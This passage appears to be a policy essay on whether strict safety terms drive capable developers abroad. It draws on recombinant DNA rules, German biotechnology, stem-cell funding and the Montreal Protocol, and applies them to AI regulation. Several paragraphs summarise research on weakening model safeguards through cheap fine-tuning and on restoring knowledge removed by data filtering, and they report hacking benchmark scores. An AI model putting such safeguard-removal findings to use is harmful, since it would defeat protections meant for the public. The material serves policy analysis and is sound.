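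The same papers show that the rules made Cambridge more attractive to Biogen. The company had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in Malden, another nearby city, had raised concerns about its work. An executive wrote that Cambridge had already been through its dispute over DNA, while the surrounding communities remained uncertain. However, in Banker & Tradesman's *A New Industry Emerges in Cambridge's Industrial Wasteland*, co-founder Phillip Sharp recalls the building's location and the space to expand. Biogen probably chose Cambridge mainly for access to the universities and secondarily for its settled rules.

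A second company, the Genetics Institute, is a better test because the three cities it considered were all close to Harvard. Maniatis founded it in 1980 with Mark Ptashne, another Harvard biologist.

| City | Rules when the company arrived | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Somerville | None | About 200 residents attended a meeting, the city refused a permit and the company gave up |
| Boston | None | Residents objected, the city wrote new rules and the company opened a laboratory |
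| Cambridge | Strict, revised in 1981 | The company moved there in 1982 |

The company met the most resistance where there were no rules. But it left Boston partly because its site there had no room for manufacturing, so the rules don't fully explain its final move.

Early Californian companies, by contrast, seem to have avoided towns that were likely to regulate them. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand regulation, and Cetus put its DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, for a similar reason. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them. Companies in both regions stayed near their scientists and looked for the town least likely to interfere later, which around Boston happened to be the one with the strictest rules.

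Suppose a plant would earn 100. In a town whose rules cost 10 to follow, it would earn 90. In a town with no rules but a 20% chance of a ban that makes the plant worthless, it would earn 80 on average. The strict town is the better choice if the chance of a ban is above 10%.

Biogen's negotiations with Cambridge fit this reasoning. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but objected to annual permit reviews because they would have allowed the city to close a plant that had cost millions. The council settled for an annual inspection. Biogen even helped restore the rules, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978.

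Companies that left Cambridge after 2001 mostly wanted cheaper or larger premises. Sable puts rents at $60–80 per square foot in Cambridge and $20–30 in the suburbs. By then the industry had come to want local rules. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, Scheffler observes that the state's biotechnology council and property developers had replaced activists as the people asking for them.

### German firms and American laboratories

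In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst tried to build a plant in Frankfurt to make genetically engineered insulin. Officials approved the second stage, then reversed their decision, and the dispute drew attention to West Germany's lack of binding rules for such plants, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. The nearly finished $38 million plant stood idle from 1987.

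Meanwhile, other German companies were building laboratories in the United States. The Scientist's *New Biotech Lab to Give BASF US Presence* calls this an "exodus". BASF chose Worcester, Massachusetts, for a $100 million research centre, and Bayer announced laboratories in Connecticut and California.

Germany passed a genetic engineering law in 1990. The revised *Genetic Engineering Act* (1993) sorts work by safety level and requires laboratories and plants to be authorised or notified to the authorities. AICGS (2011), a research institute on German-American relations, blames the 1990 law for stunting German biotechnology and notes that several chemical companies moved their biotechnology research abroad.

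The law can't have caused BASF's move, though. The company chose the United States in 1988 and signed a contract for the Worcester site in February 1989, as Leff reported in the trade newspaper BioWorld. BASF may have been avoiding the political dispute or a law it expected, but it acted before anyone knew what the law would require.

American science and customers were also attractive, and The Scientist attributes BASF's decision to both pressure at home and new markets. Massachusetts towns had been adding rules on recombinant DNA throughout the 1980s, so avoiding rules was probably not BASF's only reason for going there. Worcester is about an hour's drive from Boston's universities and hospitals, which is a good reason for a company to go there regardless of German law.

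Differences between the German companies also suggest that regulation wasn't decisive. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, describes Bayer as well advanced in spreading its work across Europe, North America and Japan, and Hoechst as concentrated on Europe and still catching up. Hoechst had the idle plant, so if trouble with permits were the main reason to go abroad, it should have been ahead of Bayer. But a company with a nearly finished plant at home has more to lose by abandoning it.

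Opposition can also hold a company back without making it leave. Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* describes a study of six companies that made up 80% of Germany's research-intensive drug industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the movement against biotechnology made it harder for supporters of the technology inside these companies to form effective coalitions, although executives did not consciously give in to the protesters.

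### When the customers don't want the product

BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, in 2012. The old headquarters was due to shrink from 157 staff to 11 (eFeedLink, 2012). In 2004, BASF had threatened to move its plant research abroad if German law continued to restrict it, according to a trade report reposted in GMWatch's *BASF tries to bully German government* (2004).

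BASF said it was moving because most European consumers, farmers and politicians didn't accept genetically modified crops, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). In ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012), the head of the business also mentioned "regulatory conditions", but as a reason to doubt that BASF could sell such crops in Europe.

BASF's choices support that explanation. Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* reports that the company stopped developing products meant only for European farmers, but kept research sites in Ghent and Berlin and continued with the EU approvals it had already applied for. A company driven out by research rules would have closed those laboratories too. BASF's expected European revenue, R in the condition for staying, had fallen so low that even modest costs weren't worth paying. Leading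 AI companies don't have this problem, because European demand for their products is strong.

### Stem cells and federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them involved destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed. The policy was motivated by ethics rather than safety, and it didn't restrict research funded by states or private donors.

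*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to measure what happened to American research. It counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. For comparison, it did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the 2001 policy affected only stem cells.

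Suppose American follow-on papers on stem cells rose by 20% while foreign ones doubled, and that both rose at the same rate in RNA interference. American stem cell research would then be 40% below the expected level, because 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6.

Furman and colleagues estimate that the shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, they found a clear fall only in 2002 and 2003. Other stem cell research is a worse comparison, though, because scientists could easily switch to it from embryonic stem cell work.

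The policy came too late to explain most of the fall in 2001. Projects took roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so papers published that year mostly reflect decisions made before August. Scientists had been uncertain about funding since the 2000 election, and the new administration had put grant proposals on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have discouraged research.

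The average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. After 2003 the top universities recovered almost completely, while the others recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, compared with about $24 million in federal spending on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Harvard had to keep the privately funded work physically separate from federally funded laboratories, which a poorer university might not have been able to afford.

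American scientists could also keep contributing to the field without leaving the country by working with partners abroad, who did the work that federal money couldn't support. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell further behind and stayed behind longer.

This is strong evidence for one part of the usual objection to strict terms, that the strongest institutions can get around them. The restriction had its most lasting effect on weaker institutions, because the strongest could find other money. But they did so without leaving the United States.

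Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist in San Francisco, decided to move to Britain before Bush announced the policy, and blamed political uncertainty. Sable also mentions Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two well-known cancer researchers who went to Singapore out of frustration with American politics and budget cuts. Singapore was spending heavily to recruit foreign scientists at the time, so they might have been tempted anyway.

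A survey quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) found that stem cell scientists were significantly more likely to have received job offers than biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem cell scientists wanted to work. But the addresses on these scientists' papers show no clear exodus from the United States, only a brief and statistically uncertain rise in moves abroad in 2003.

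In November 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Among human embryonic stem cell scientists who moved to a new city, the share choosing California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to normal. The money can't have started the national recovery in research, which began in 2004, because lawsuits held up the funds until 2006. The money may have kept some scientists in the country, but California also had a favorable law, so we can't tell which attracted them.

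### What made leaders move, and how AI differs

The clearest departures happened when scientists couldn't do the work or didn't know whether they would be allowed to. Maniatis left during a ban, Pedersen left before the new policy was known, and BASF chose Worcester while Germany still had no binding law. Biogen and the Genetics Institute accepted demanding rules once they knew what the rules were. Clear rules alone may not be enough, since both companies also needed to be near Harvard and MIT, and there is no comparable evidence that Germany's 1990 law brought research back.

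AI companies would find it much harder to move their research than biologists did. At Cold Spring Harbor, Maniatis and four colleagues worked in a former kitchen, and Biogen's first laboratory in Cambridge was an old machine shop. A frontier AI lab needs enormous data centres, which take years to build, and the US government could stop it from building replacements abroad. A short local moratorium like Cambridge's might therefore delay an AI lab's work without driving the lab away.

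Individual AI researchers can still leave as easily as biologists could, if another company with enough computing power will hire them. They can also work from another country and use a data centre remotely. A rule on where people do research would therefore be easier to escape than a rule on data centres, much as Gilbert could keep his job at Harvard and do the restricted experiments in Britain.

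Conditions on public funding would have little effect on leading AI companies, because they rely mainly on private money. Harvard's stem cell scientists had to raise millions from donors before they could work without public funding.

It may also be harder to give AI developers the certainty Biogen wanted. Fears about recombinant DNA faded as scientists gained experience with it, so Cambridge could keep its rules fairly stable. AI models become more capable every few months, and a government that promised not to change its rules might soon have to either break that promise or leave a new danger unregulated.

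## Which safety terms keep capable developers inside?

A developer stays under a safety term as long as R(1 − d) − F ≥ A, where A is what the developer could earn by leaving and d and F are the costs of staying. A government can therefore keep the developer inside by lowering A, d or F. It can also protect R by stopping rivals outside the term from taking the developer's customers. Some safeguards can be built into the model itself, where they keep working even if later users ignore every rule.

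### Making exit costly

The simplest way to lower A is to base a duty on where developers sell instead of where they are based. Ports inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign developers who sell in the EU. But the pressure to comply depends on the size of the market. Suppose a developer earns 20 in the EU and 50 in the US, and complying with a strict rule would cost it 25 in total, whether one or both markets adopt the rule. If only the EU adopts it, the developer does better to leave the EU and lose 20. If the US adopts it too, leaving both markets would cost 70, so the developer complies.

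The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put this kind of pressure on whole countries. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. The chemicals included CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also agreed to ban imports of refrigerators and other goods containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. Each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, so the pressure to join grew.

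The best example is South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 though it could probably have become self-sufficient in the chemicals the treaty controlled. In 1990 it made 52% of those it used, up from 36% a year earlier. But staying out could have hurt its electronics exports, worth $13.5 billion in 1989, because the treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, even if they contained none.

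Trade limits explain only part of the treaty's success, and the OECD considers it impossible to isolate their effect. Few developing countries joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to help them pay for compliance. China and India had made clear that they would join only if they got enough money. Richer countries had their own reasons to act. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interests. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available and that most countries stood to gain more than they paid. The trade limits probably mattered most to countries like Korea, which had large exports at risk.

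An AI treaty could similarly bar its members from buying models from developers who reject its terms. The main harm would be to customers in the member countries, who would lose access to good products. Enforcement would also be difficult. In 1993, the Montreal Protocol's members dropped the idea of restricting goods made with CFCs because testing for traces was either very expensive or impossible. Software written by a banned AI model would be about as hard to recognise, and people could still download open weights.

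Control over chips and cloud computing could put more pressure on a lab, because a lab that lost access to them couldn't train its next model for any market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. The US government could therefore require chipmakers and cloud companies to supply only labs that accept certain safety terms. Cloud contracts would be the better tool, because a cloud company can cut off a lab that breaks the terms, while a lab keeps the chips it has bought.

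Smuggling weakens these controls, but it probably doesn't provide enough chips to supply a leading lab. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,300 chips, or 0.3% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But other routes may be larger. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official alleged Moonshot had access to advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips. If that is right, the controls failed to keep those chips from one of the strongest open-weight developers.

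Gomes mainly objects that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes activity to places where nobody can monitor it. Trust is also a problem, because the power to restrict access belongs mostly to one government. In June 2026, that government forced Anthropic's two best models offline without explaining its concern in detail. Labs elsewhere would have good reason to look for other suppliers.

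### Making it safe to commit

A lab may be willing to accept a safety term but not to go first. Labs' own policies address this with competitor clauses, which let a lab loosen a promise if rivals fall short. A minimum participation clause addresses it earlier by binding nobody until enough parties have joined.

Suppose labs A, B and C are considering a pact. The table shows how much each gains or loses compared with having no pact, counting both lost business and the lower risk of a disaster. For now, assume that a lab outside the pact neither gains nor loses.

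| Labs in the pact | Gain for A or B as a member | Gain for C as a member |
|---|---|---|
| One | −4 | −6 |
| Two | +1 | −2 |
| Three | +4 | +3 |

C will join only if A and B both do. A and B would each benefit even with only one partner, but whichever signs first loses 4 if nobody follows. So all three may wait, even though they would all be better off in the pact.

A clause that delays the duties until two labs have signed solves this problem, because A and B can then sign without the risk of being bound alone. Once both have signed, C gains 3 by joining them.

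The two-lab clause fails if C can profit from its rivals' restraint. Suppose C would gain 5 as the only lab outside, because customers would switch to its faster releases. C would then stay out. A clause requiring all three labs would bring it in, because its refusal would cancel the pact and leave it with no gain. But this works only if C believes that A and B would give up their two-lab deal, which is worth 1 to each. The three-lab clause also lets any one lab block the pact or demand weaker terms.

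*Earth stewardship* makes a similar point about climate agreements. If each country prefers to do its part once most others have committed, it is less tempted to defect, and the remaining problem is coordination.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Small countries therefore couldn't bring it into force alone. An AI pact could likewise set a threshold based on labs' shares of computing capacity, so that 20 minor developers couldn't bring it into force without the leading ones.

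The main drawback of such a clause is that nobody has any duties until enough members join the pact. Competition law might also forbid rival labs from agreeing to slow down together, unless a government approved the pact or wrote it into law.

The clause also does little to keep labs in the pact. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to match one another's emission cuts, and finds that the promises become "cheap talk" if countries are free to break them. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a common fund that pays members refunds for cutting emissions, so that a country loses money if it leaves. AI labs could pay deposits into a similar fund, but the deposits would have to be very large, because a lab that expected to earn billions from an early release could accept losing a small one.

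### Making compliance cheaper

A threshold of revenue or computing power spares small developers the fixed costs of a safety law, but it can leave the leader as the only developer the law covers. Suppose a leader has revenue of 100 and would keep 70 if it left, while a small rival has 20 and would keep 14. A law requires paperwork with a fixed cost of 8 and a safety test that delays each new model. The delay costs each developer 5% of its revenue if everyone has to wait, but it costs the leader 25% if only the leader has to wait, because some of its customers switch to rivals.

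| Who is covered | Leader keeps, if it stays | Small rival keeps, if it stays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, for everything | 87 | 11 | The rival leaves |
| Only the leader | 67 | At least 20 | The leader leaves |
| Both for the test, only the leader for the paperwork | 87 | 19 | Both stay |

In this example, the best law exempts the small firm from the paperwork but not from the test. A public body could run the test so that small firms don't have to pay for it, but this would cost taxpayers money, and a slow tester would delay everybody. The exemption matters less if small firms' models are too weak to attract the leader's customers, but a developer with modest revenue can now build a model close to the frontier.

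The compute thresholds in the EU and California are fairly easy to check, but many dangerous changes to a model need hardly any compute. Gomes cites research in which further training on just ten examples, costing less than $0.20, weakened a model's safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the actual danger more closely, but regulators would need tests that developers can't manipulate.

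Shared standards can also reduce costs for leading developers. If five countries each require a separate safety report that costs 2 units, a developer pays 10. If all five accept the same report, the developer pays 2 and the public loses no protection. However, a weakness in the shared standard would affect all five countries, and negotiators might settle for whatever the most reluctant country will accept.

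Governments can also offer legal protection, often called a safe harbour, to developers that follow a recognised standard. The EU's Code of Practice offers its signatories a milder version. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it 500. Its expected loss is 10 a year, so a safe harbour that halves the risk is worth 5. If the developer can get this protection only by staying, the protection would offset more than half of a fixed cost of 8.

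The objection to safe harbours is that someone harmed by a model might be unable to recover damages because its developer had followed a standard that turned out to be inadequate. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers that the standard missed. A government could reduce both problems by making the protection expire after a year or two and limiting it to dangers the standard covers.

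### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that its model never learns it. People can remove trained refusals quite easily because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, but to undo filtering they have to teach the model the missing material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used public questions about biology as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A second version also used a small classifier late in training to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had caught. They saw no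 loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

Researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred. Filtering also survived further training on Wikipedia text, which quickly defeated a leading alternative safeguard. This matters because companies that adapt models for innocent purposes can weaken safeguards by accident.

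These results don't show that filtering would stop a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and a well-funded group could train for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped, but none of their defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and frontier models are far larger than the ones in the study.

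Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable model made by training K3 further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become better at hacking as a by-product of security material in its training. Moonshot removed this material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack.

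| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%, but the 90.5% version was never released to the public. The released model is far better at hacking than K3. The score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57 without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

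Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which are a large part of what customers pay for. Another reason may be that Moonshot started from a finished model, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. The two studies used such different tests that we can't tell how much each reason matters.

Moonshot argues that open-weight models shouldn't extend what hackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also points out that open models help people find and fix flaws in old software. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company behind a closed model can cut off a hacker's account, and nobody can take back downloaded weights. A hacker could also use DeepSeek's model instead, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

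Still, a capable developer can accept filtering without giving up much performance. According to Constantin, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot did the filtering although it had signed neither the EU's Code nor the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Filtering doesn't depend on the consent of the people who later use the model, but the developer must still choose to do it or be required to by law.

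### When losing a developer is worth it

Stricter terms may be worth losing some participants. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) observes that democratic countries have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most of which lack effective monitoring or enforcement. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds a trade-off in a theoretical model between agreements with few members that are deep and long-lived and agreements with many that are shallow and short-lived. It also finds that an agreement can start small and grow.

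Suppose five developers are equally dangerous. Mild terms would reduce the danger from each by 10% and keep all five, so the total danger would fall by 10%. Strict terms would reduce it by 60% for each developer that stays. Even if two left and took no precautions, the total would fall by 36%.

The answer changes if the two developers that leave are the most capable. If they account for 80% of the danger, strict terms reduce the total by only 12%. If they also attract customers and staff from the others, and become a tenth more dangerous as a result, the reduction shrinks to about 4%, and mild terms would be better.

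Strict terms are worth losing some developers only if those who stay account for most of the danger and those who leave don't grow much at their expense. The Montreal Protocol met the first condition. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified it initially, but these included all the major producers. The kind of harm matters too. Each lab that accepts strict terms reduces the risk of losing control of a model, but strict terms may do little against weapons if even one capable developer stays outside.

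A government can sometimes set strict terms and still keep wide participation. Members of the Montreal Protocol added stricter rules in separate amendments, which bound only the countries that ratified them. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, 116 the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment. Some of the difference was probably just delay. A country that hadn't ratified an amendment still had to follow the rules it had already accepted, but it counted as a non-member for trade in the newly covered chemicals, which gave it a reason to ratify. A government could similarly let AI developers choose between accepting only basic terms and accepting stricter ones as well, and give those that accept both access to more markets or computing power.

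This gradual approach works best when a late joiner can still undo most of the harm. Korea could stop making CFCs after it joined, but a developer that had already released the weights of a dangerous model couldn't take them back.
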